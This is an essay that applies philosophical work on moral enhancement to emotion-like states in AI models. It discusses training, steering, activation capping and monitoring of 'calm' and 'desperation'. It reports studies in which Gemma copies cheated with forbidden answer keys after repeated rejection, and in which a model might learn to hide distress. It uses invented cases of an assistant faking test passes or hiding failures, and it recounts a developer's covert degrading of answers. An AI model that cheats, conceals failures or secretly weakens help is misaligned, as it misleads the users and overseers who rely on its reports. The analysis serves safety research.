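Kant's shopkeeper also illustrates the argument from unreliability, because the desire for profit leads to fair prices only while the market rewards them. A drug that weakened every violent impulse would be similarly unreliable. It would prevent many assaults but also stop people from using force on the rare occasions when they should. Deliberation is supposed to be more reliable because it produces moral knowledge, which people can apply in new situations.

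Douglas has two answers. One is that people may learn what is right by regularly doing it, although they would be unreliable while they learned. The other is that a treatment that removes anger or bias may let people see reasons they had missed, such as the value of giving to charity. The treatment might not work, but moral arguments don't always make people more generous either.

These answers are a defence of treatments that help people recognise reasons, but the blunt anti-violence drug is still unreliable. An engineer should therefore take this argument the most seriously of the four, because the objection is to what the state does in other circumstances, which she can test.

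### Whose conclusions, and whose reasoning

Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, uses "direct" differently from Harris and Douglas, who use it for changes that do not go through someone's thinking. For Schaefer, a *direct* enhancement aims to bring people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks is correct. An *indirect* one aims to make people more reliable at reaching correct moral conclusions, without specifying what those are. Schaefer therefore counts teaching children that murder is wrong as direct enhancement, while Harris considers it ordinary education.

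Schaefer objects to large-scale programmes of direct enhancement, but leaves aside the case of one person taking a pill. His argument comes from John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech. The people running such a programme may be wrong about morality, and a successful programme reduces the disagreement that might have exposed their mistake. He also values people reaching moral views by reasoning, which becomes more or less pointless if a programme fixes the result in advance. Targeting something uncontroversial, such as altruism, doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still decide how much altruism morality requires.

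The argument from fallibility applies quite well to AI systems. When a company trains a popular assistant to hold one view of when to refuse, the assistant applies that view in every conversation, including those where the view is wrong. Training an assistant to check whether a test really passed is closer to indirect enhancement. Calm could be either kind of enhancement under Schaefer's distinction. It is indirect if it helps the assistant consider the facts before reaching a conclusion, and direct if the developers add it because it pushes the assistant towards the conclusion they want.

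Others have suggested which abilities to improve. Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, recommend strengthening internal processes that generally make people such as judges and jurors more reliable. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu, in *Moral neuroenhancement*, think second-order moral capacities are more promising targets than first-order ones such as empathy. Second-order capacities are, roughly, abilities to adjust first-order ones to the situation. By this reasoning, an ability to become calm when calm is appropriate would be better than constant calm.

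In *Moral Enhancement* (2015), a reply to the legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw, Schermer and Focquaert argue that the moral difference lies in whether the person is active or passive in the change. Someone who learns to control her anger in therapy takes part in the change and can reject it if it threatens something she values. Subliminal messages require nothing of her, and hypnosis requires very little. Drugs are more likely to be objectionable because they are more likely to leave people passive. But Schermer and Focquaert accept even passive changes if people freely choose and endorse them.

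Shaw agrees that endorsement matters, but doubts that it matters how sudden a change is or whether someone could back out at will. A reckless driver who hears one moving talk from a crash victim may never drive that way again. The change is immediate, and he may be unable to undo it, but it doesn't threaten his autonomy. Shaw thinks moral dialogue is distinctive because it offers someone good reasons to change and works only if her own moral reasoning persuades her.

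Shaw also distinguishes how a change affects people from how others treat them. A natural fall in someone's hormone levels might make risks less attractive to her, but this would not make her less autonomous. If another person secretly lowered those levels to manipulate her, the effect on her could be the same, but he would have failed to respect her.

### Owning the mechanism

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, moral responsibility depends partly on an agent's history. An agent comes to own the process behind its acts by taking responsibility for it, which has three parts. The agent sees itself as the source of its behaviour and sees that its choices affect the world. It accepts that others may fairly praise or blame it for how it uses that power. And it bases this view of itself on evidence in an appropriate way. Children normally come to meet these conditions as their parents hold them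 to account. Someone controlled by a secret brain implant does not meet them, even if the implant makes her act sensibly. The person who installed it could not solve the problem by also implanting a belief that she is responsible, because she would not have got that belief from evidence.

Harry Frankfurt, the best-known opponent of historical conditions, held that people are responsible for acting on motives they identify with, however they came to have them. A thought experiment makes this plausible. An exact copy of a kind and thoughtful woman comes into existence, and five minutes later she sees a child drowning and dives in for exactly the reasons that would have moved the original. The copy has no past in which she could have taken responsibility for anything, but it would be strange to deny that the rescue shows kindness.

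Frankfurt seems right about what an act shows about an agent's present concerns, though Fischer and Ravizza may still be right about whether it is fair to hold the agent accountable. Altehenger and colleagues draw much the same distinction in the case of the manipulated driver. The agent's present concerns matter more for judging the source of a good report.

If an implant makes a selfish man generous for one afternoon, we learn little about him, because he will be selfish again by evening. An implant that permanently changed what he cares about would be different, because the change would last and would connect more with the rest of his mind. We can assess both of these features without adding a condition about how the change was produced.

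### Why "directly produced" is the wrong test for a model

Human enhancement adds something to a person who already has a character, whereas a language model has no character before training. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write the desired text. In *The Morality of Moral Neuroenhancement*, Douglas (2015) counts an intervention as direct if it alters brain states without changing the agent's surroundings or engaging its capacity to deliberate. Training fits that description fairly well, though the texts that a model learns from are a little like surroundings. This process also produced the assistant's knowledge of payroll, its ability to reason and whatever concern for users it has. If being produced directly discredited the assistant's calm, it would discredit these traits too, and no model could ever act well.

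Lack of consent doesn't distinguish the bad cases either. Part of Douglas's defence of Andrew is that Andrew chose his treatment, whereas no model chose its initial training. A developer could train an assistant to endorse its training afterwards, but that endorsement would be weak evidence for the same reason that an implanted belief in one's own responsibility is. The other part of the defence still works, because nobody's motives originate entirely within them. Children don't consent to their upbringing, but we don't think less of the honesty they learn from it.

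Harris's argument about the freedom to fall also has to be adapted for AI systems. There is not much reason to preserve an assistant's freedom to fake test results, but there is good reason to preserve its ability to depart from its usual behaviour when that is right. A state that bypasses the assistant's reasoning would weaken that ability.

How a state was produced is still useful evidence of how an assistant will behave. Two assistants in exactly the same state would be equally likely to give any particular answer to the same input, whatever their pasts. But an engineer can test only a small sample of inputs. If she knows that the calm came from training only on programming conversations, she has a reason to test it on medical ones.

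### Three ways to make an assistant calm

Suppose three companies want their payroll assistants to stay calm after a failed speed test. The first steers its assistant while it works. The second trains its assistant on examples of calm, honest replies. The third trains on such examples and on explanations of why honesty matters and why an honest failure is useful to a developer. The invented readings below show that steering and training on examples can look the same in an ordinary case but differ in others.

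| Calm reading | Before any change | Steered | Examples, learned well | Examples, learned badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speed test fails, and the developer can relax the limit | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All the tests pass | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| The speed test fails, and the code has already underpaid staff | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The steering adds 3 everywhere, so the added calm doesn't depend on the situation. An engineer could switch it on only when a probe detects repeated failures, but then it would depend on her rule and on whatever the probe happens to detect. It would also vanish if a software update broke the steering code. These are weaknesses, but they don't make the steered calm a bypassing state, since calm that only removes interference can come from anywhere. And because the engineer can turn the steering off, she can easily check how the assistant behaves without it. (Users might object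 if the company hid the steering from them, but their complaint would be about the concealment.)

Training on examples changes how the model responds to what it reads, so the calm can depend on features that matter. In the column for examples learned well, the assistant becomes calmer because this particular failure is easy to fix. In the column for examples learned badly, it has only learned to be calm after the word "failed". Both would fit the training examples if none of them involved serious harm. The risk is real, because the models that Dong and colleagues trained learned in much this narrow way. Training might also produce only a calmer tone.

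Training on explanations looks most like the education that Harris prefers, but the resemblance is partly misleading because a person can reject a bad argument, whereas ordinary training makes a text more probable whether its argument is good or bad. Ordinary training therefore doesn't meet Shaw's requirement that the change work only through persuasion. Something closer to moral dialogue happens later, when a user gives the finished assistant an argument that it can accept or dispute.

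The advantage of explanations is that they may give the assistant a reason to be honest as well as calm it, for example by teaching it that a developer can act on an honest failure report. The explanation must also be true. Shaw describes a person whose self-control improves because someone tricked her into thinking she had taken a pill for it. A company could similarly calm its assistant by training it to believe that failures never hurt anyone, but the assistant would then stay calm even when a failure left workers unpaid.

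Explanations may also help with a difficulty shown in the table. The payroll assistant lies when its calm is low, but low calm is appropriate when the code has already underpaid staff. If examples taught it only to feel the appropriate amount of calm, it would be least honest when the news was worst. If it had also learned why staff need the truth, it would have that reason to act on.

The assistant might instead have learned only to recite the explanation. To find out, the engineer could ask for a function that returns stored answers, for a classroom demonstration where everyone knows it is fake. The code is the same as in a faked pass, but it deceives nobody. An assistant that understands why faking a pass is wrong should write the function and label it clearly. One that has only learned the pattern will probably refuse and calmly explain that staff depend on correct pay.

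## Deciding whether to keep, train or limit the state

An engineer who knows how calm affects the payroll assistant, and how it arose, still has to decide what to do about it. She can leave the calm alone, monitor it, train the assistant to keep it within a moderate range, steer it while the assistant works, or train the assistant to be honest without it. Often she should combine some of these.

### Leaving the state alone and monitoring it

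If calm makes the assistant better at telling failing functions from passing ones, and is there when the assistant needs it, the obvious choice is to leave it alone, since retraining might break something that works. An engineer who does so still has to repeat her tests after every update, because the calm may change even if nobody sets out to change it. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got its emotion representations largely from its initial training on text, and that later training made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less so. Jhaveri and colleagues warn that training a model to avoid risks could shift states like these as a side effect.

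Monitoring provides a check between updates. The company could measure the assistant's calm before each report and have a person rerun the tests whenever it is low. Anthropic suggests treating spikes in desperation as a similar early warning. Because desperation can arise in many situations, monitoring it might catch misconduct that nobody thought to put on a watchlist.

The warning may be weak, though. If desperation predicts misbehaviour no better than it did in Gemma 3 27B, a reading two standard deviations above average would raise a 50 per cent chance of misbehaviour to only about 63 per cent. That is useful for deciding which reports to check first, but it is not good evidence that any particular report is fake.

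### What retraining cost Gemma

The main evidence on the downsides of training such states comes from the same work on Gemma. Jhaveri and colleagues scored the frustration in the model's final reply from 0 to 10, and compared conversations where users rejected its answers with matched conversations where they did not. Rejection raised the score by 2 to 4 points. The researchers then trained copies of the model in different ways to see how much each method reduced this rise.

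They also tested whether each copy could still correct errors by making one step wrong in worked solutions to school maths problems and having the copy continue from there. They left some solutions correct to detect any copy that changed correct steps too.

One copy of Gemma learned from 6,000 of the model's own correct solutions, narrated in a calm tone, and from 1,500 episodes of finding and fixing a planted error. Its frustration rose 1.78 points less than the original's, and it repaired wrong steps slightly more often. The calm tone did not matter much. Neutral narration with the same error review cut the rise by 1.20 points. Calm narration without review cut it by 1.18, but that copy became slightly worse at repairing errors.

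Two other methods reduced frustration but did more harm to the model's ability to catch or repair errors. One trained the model towards a joyful character, and the other trained it on 15,172 invented documents about a fictional field of research, which presented failed attempts as a normal early part of any long effort. The joyful copy caught 24.5 per cent of planted errors in complete solutions, compared with 40.5 per cent for the original. For the copy trained on the documents, the share of wrong steps repaired was 23 percentage points lower.

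Yet these two copies behaved best. When the researchers gave every copy the same conversation, with seven rejections followed by a chance to misbehave, the joyful character cut the rate of misbehaviour by 0.292, the documents by 0.391, and calm narration with review by 0.185. The table combines these results with the published differences between conversations with and without rejections.

| Training | Misbehaviour after seven rejections | Extra misbehaviour due to rejection | Repair of wrong steps |
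|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.16 | (baseline) |
| Calm narration with review | 0.46 | 0.12 | 3 to 6 points better |
| Neutral narration with review | 0.48 | 0.18 | About the same |
| Calm narration without review | 0.53 | 0.18 | 2 to 3 points worse |
| Joyful character | 0.36 | 0.03 | 5 points worse |
| Documents about failure | 0.26 | −0.03 | 23 points worse |

The narration copies misbehaved less in general, but rejection still made them behave worse by about as much as before. Rejection made almost no difference to the behaviour of the other two copies, which also lost error correction. Both effects may come from a single change. A model that responds less to failure is less likely to use a forbidden answer key, but it may also be less likely to notice a wrong step. A wrong value is a reason to correct a calculation, so if this explanation is right, these two copies behave better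 partly because they respond less to a kind of reason they need.

The copy trained on documents repaired fewer real errors than the original but flagged more correct solutions for fixing (21 per cent, against 10 per cent), so it had not simply become more reluctant to find fault. The joyful copy may only have become more reluctant, since Jhaveri and colleagues give no false alarm rate for it.

The 23-point loss has other possible explanations. The copies that learned from error review had practised the skill that the test measured, and the others had not, but this could hardly account for more than a few points. Training on thousands of documents about a fictional subject may also have made the model read less carefully, for reasons unrelated to frustration. Or the copy may have taken the documents' message too far and treated a wrong step as a normal part of the work, in which case a belief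 caused the loss, not a dulled state. Rejection also made the original model more frustrated without making it worse at correcting errors, which is evidence against a close link between frustration and error correction.

These results come from one model, and Jhaveri and colleagues trained the joyful copy and the document copy only once each, but they are still a good reason to check for more than misconduct after retraining. Ordinary benchmarks may also not reveal the damage, because calm narration without review weakened the model's error correction but didn't change its accuracy on maths problems.

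### Training a model to stop showing emotion

An easier method is to train only on how the model sounds. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, paired 280 frustrated replies to number puzzles with calm replies to the same puzzles, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm ones. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of question and to longer conversations. Reassurance in the prompt worked much less well. Even when they wrote in the prompt that Gemma didn't take failure personally, 10.5 per cent of replies were highly frustrated.

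The argument against training a model to write calm replies is that its representation of desperation may stay just as strong and only stop affecting its words. Training that rewards only calm words does not favour weakening the representation over hiding it. A model that learns to hide it may still cheat under pressure, but without the desperate wording that would have warned a reader. Anthropic adds that the model might learn a general habit of concealment, which could spread beyond emotion.

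Soligo and colleagues report that Gemma's internal signs of negative emotion fell along with the visible ones, so the model seems not to have simply learned to hide them. They caution that in more capable models, removing the expression without dealing with its causes may not be enough. They would rather developers prevented the instability earlier in training, and their comparisons suggest this is possible. Before assistant training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models showed similar amounts of distress. Assistant training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

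The other copies of Gemma also show why an engineer should not rely on tone. Jhaveri and colleagues trained five copies, and ranking them by internal frustration readings gave nearly the same order as ranking them by misbehaviour. How frustrated the replies sounded was a less accurate guide to misbehaviour. The joyful copy sounded calmest, for example, but the document copy misbehaved least.

An assistant can reveal that it is under pressure without displaying distress. It could write that two approaches have failed, that it is inclined to force a result, and that someone should check the next attempt. A company can reasonably object to payroll software that panics, but a message like this gives users the same warning calmly.

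### Aiming for a moderate range

Jhaveri and colleagues recommend keeping a model's dispositions within a benign range rather than making the model as functionally happy as possible. In their view, a model in a very low state may cheat or give up, and one in a very high state may flatter users and comply too easily. The finding that relaxed states made Claude Mythos Preview more destructive supports their argument.

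They also oppose removing such states altogether. According to one influential theory in psychology, emotions signal how quickly someone is progressing towards a goal, so frustration signals that an approach isn't working. A similar signal could help a model decide when to persist, change its approach or ask for help. A model without it might be harder to predict and no safer.

The benign range is harder to locate. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a hostile user who grew angrier about drafting errors while the model's internal signs of anxiety rose. The company is unsure how far to address such states, since they may sometimes be appropriate. The payroll assistant's calm should sometimes be low too, so the benign range is better defined by what the assistant does than by a fixed band of readings.

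### Steering during use

An engineer who wants to limit a state without retraining can intervene only when it leaves its usual range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested this method, which they call *activation capping*, on a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other characters it can play. If *h* is the list of activations, *v* the direction and τ the lowest permitted reading, capping replaces *h* with

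*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current reading. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 3. A reading of 1 is 2 too low, so the formula adds 2*v* and brings it up to 3. A reading of 5 stays as it is.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on two models prompted to play characters likely to give harmful answers. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without reducing scores on four tests of general ability, including one of emotional intelligence. The 60 per cent figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the best using the same kinds of test.

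Nobody in this study set a minimum level of calm, but doing so has a clear advantage over adding calm everywhere because it changes only low readings. In the earlier invented example, a minimum of 3 would leave the assistant's calm at 6 when all the tests passed. But it would raise calm to 3 both after an easily fixed failure and after the code had underpaid staff, so the assistant would be equally calm about a minor problem and a serious one.

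### Honesty without calm

The most ambitious choice is to make the assistant's honesty independent of its calm. An engineer could put the assistant through long runs of failure, steer it towards desperation in some of them, and reward accurate reports throughout, both on functions that pass and on functions that fail. She would not have to decide how calm the assistant should be. By Arpaly's standard, an assistant whose concern for users persists under pressure would deserve more credit for its honesty.

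Jhaveri and colleagues point out that developers usually evaluate a fresh copy of a model, which tests only one state. To improve testing, they recommend starting some evaluations after the model has had a series of successes or failures.

Gemma was not trained in this way, and the study's results suggest a risk. The copies whose conduct depended least on rejection were the ones that got worse at correcting errors. The engineer would therefore have to check that her assistant still registers failure and reports it honestly.

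### When a bypassing state is acceptable

Responding to reasons is sometimes a weakness. Someone who wants a recipe for a nerve agent can claim to be a defence chemist, and the assistant has no way to check. The more weight it gives to that claim, the easier it is to fool. An assistant that refuses automatically can't be fooled this way, but it also refuses real defence chemists.

A state that makes the assistant refuse without weighing reasons is acceptable when the harm would be grave and hard to undo, and when good reasons to help are rare or the assistant cannot verify them. The state should also make the assistant refuse openly, so that a real chemist, for example, knows to ask a colleague or appeal to the company. People can then weigh the reasons that the assistant does not. Open refusals also reveal the safeguard's mistakes, because users complain about them.

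The refusal still earns the assistant no moral credit, but a company can use such a safeguard just as it can use a lock.

### The undisclosed limits on Claude Fable 5

For a short time in June 2026, Anthropic used a hidden safeguard. It released Claude Fable 5 with detectors for certain requests, including ones about cybersecurity and biology. For most of these, Fable would hand over to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. But for requests for help with building frontier language models, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user", according to the original system card (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable would keep answering, but less effectively, through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

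According to the system card, Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It also had a practical reason for secrecy. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to cover more requests and blocks more harmless ones.

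Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers objected to the covert limits within hours. They argued that a tool should either do what someone asks or openly refuse. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed the policy. The system card revised on 11 June describes a visible switch to Opus in the company's apps. For developers who connect their own software to Fable, the default is to block the request and give a reason.

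The original card did not specify what the steering would represent, so it may not have involved anything like an emotion. But the safeguard bypassed reasons, because once the detector fired, it weakened the answer whether the user was a student or a rival company. It was also worse than an automatic refusal, which would have let the user look for help elsewhere. Instead, the user received a deliberately weakened answer that looked like Fable's best, and might build on subtly bad engineering advice.

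Hiding a limit also makes users doubt the answers to many requests it doesn't affect. Mowshowitz argues that a limit on 0.03 per cent of requests could make users suspicious of 3 per cent, and that a visible limit applied ten times as often would do less damage. He also says, in Anthropic's favour, that every AI company's training inhibits some answers in ways users can't see. This is a good argument against requiring developers to disclose every disposition they train, but it is less convincing as a defence of deliberately weakening an answer while letting the user think the model is trying to help.

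The system card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and, with them, apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched did not increase distress, but a developer who limits one state should check whether the limit produces another.

Visible safeguards have their own drawbacks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Fable's safeguards interrupted 20.9 per cent of trials. Fable scored 84.3 per cent, against 88.0 per cent for Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those safeguards. Detectors may also respond to the wrong cue. Mowshowitz quotes a user who claimed, probably as a joke, that Fable would help with his research if he kept writing "for safety reasons" and never used the word "improve".

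### Matching the choice to the evidence

| What the tests show | What to do | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The state improves sensitivity and is there when needed | Leave it alone and monitor it | A later update may weaken it |
| The state improves sensitivity but fades under pressure | Train good conduct at every strength of the state, with a floor under it meanwhile | Training may make the system worse at noticing its own mistakes |
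| The state helps at moderate strength and harms at the extremes | Train it or cap it into the range that the tests support | The right range may differ between kinds of work |
| The state only shifts the threshold, in a way that corrects a known bias | Keep it until training removes the bias | The shift becomes a fault once the bias has gone |
| The state bypasses reasons in ordinary work | Train away its influence, and have people check the affected decisions until then | Training may only hide the state |
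| The state blocks help with rare, grave harms | Accept it as a visible stop, with a way to appeal | It may stop harmless requests, and attackers may learn to reword theirs |
| The evidence is too thin to tell | Check the system's work independently | A good record so far may depend on the state |

### Three calm coding assistants

Suppose three companies each test a calm payroll assistant on 100 functions that fail and 100 that pass. Each company also asks its assistant separately which functions failed, to find out what it recognises. When their calm is weak, all three assistants give the invented results in the first row.

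| | Failing functions recognised | Failing functions reported | Passing functions reported as failing | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak calm | 96 | 30 | 2 | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| Assistant A, calm | 96 | 94 | 2 | 3.61 | 0.25 |
| Assistant B, calm | 96 | 96 | 60 | 1.50 | −1.00 |
| Assistant C, calm | 70 | 70 | 2 | 2.58 | 0.76 |

Assistant A's calm is an acceptable source of its honesty. The assistant hides 66 failures that it knows about when it isn't calm but only 2 when it is, with no increase in false alarms. The calm helps it act on reasons it already recognises. The company can use the assistant for this kind of work if it monitors the calm and has someone check reports when the reading is low. It should also train the assistant to report honestly when calm is weak, because 66 hidden failures are too many to leave to a monitor.

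Assistant B reports slightly more failures than A, but its calm only makes it readier to report failure, not better at telling which functions have really failed. If one function in ten really fails, about 85% of the failures it reports will be false, and developers will soon ignore its reports. Its calm is therefore not an acceptable source of honest reports. The company might keep it for a while as a visible stop before the monthly payroll run, where a missed fault could underpay thousands of people and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. It should then tell developers that a warning means the function needs checking, not that it has failed.

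Assistant C is the easiest to misjudge because it reports every failure it recognises, so a company that looked only for lies would think it the best of the three. Its *d′* is also much higher than with weak calm. But calm has made it miss 26 failures it would otherwise have noticed, much as some of the retrained copies of Gemma missed errors. A probe for deception would not detect these misses, because the assistant sincerely reports that those functions pass. Its calm is acceptable as a source of honesty but not as a basis for payroll work. The company should retrain it to find errors, then retest both its honesty and its error detection. Until it passes both tests, a separate program should decide whether each function has met the speed limit.
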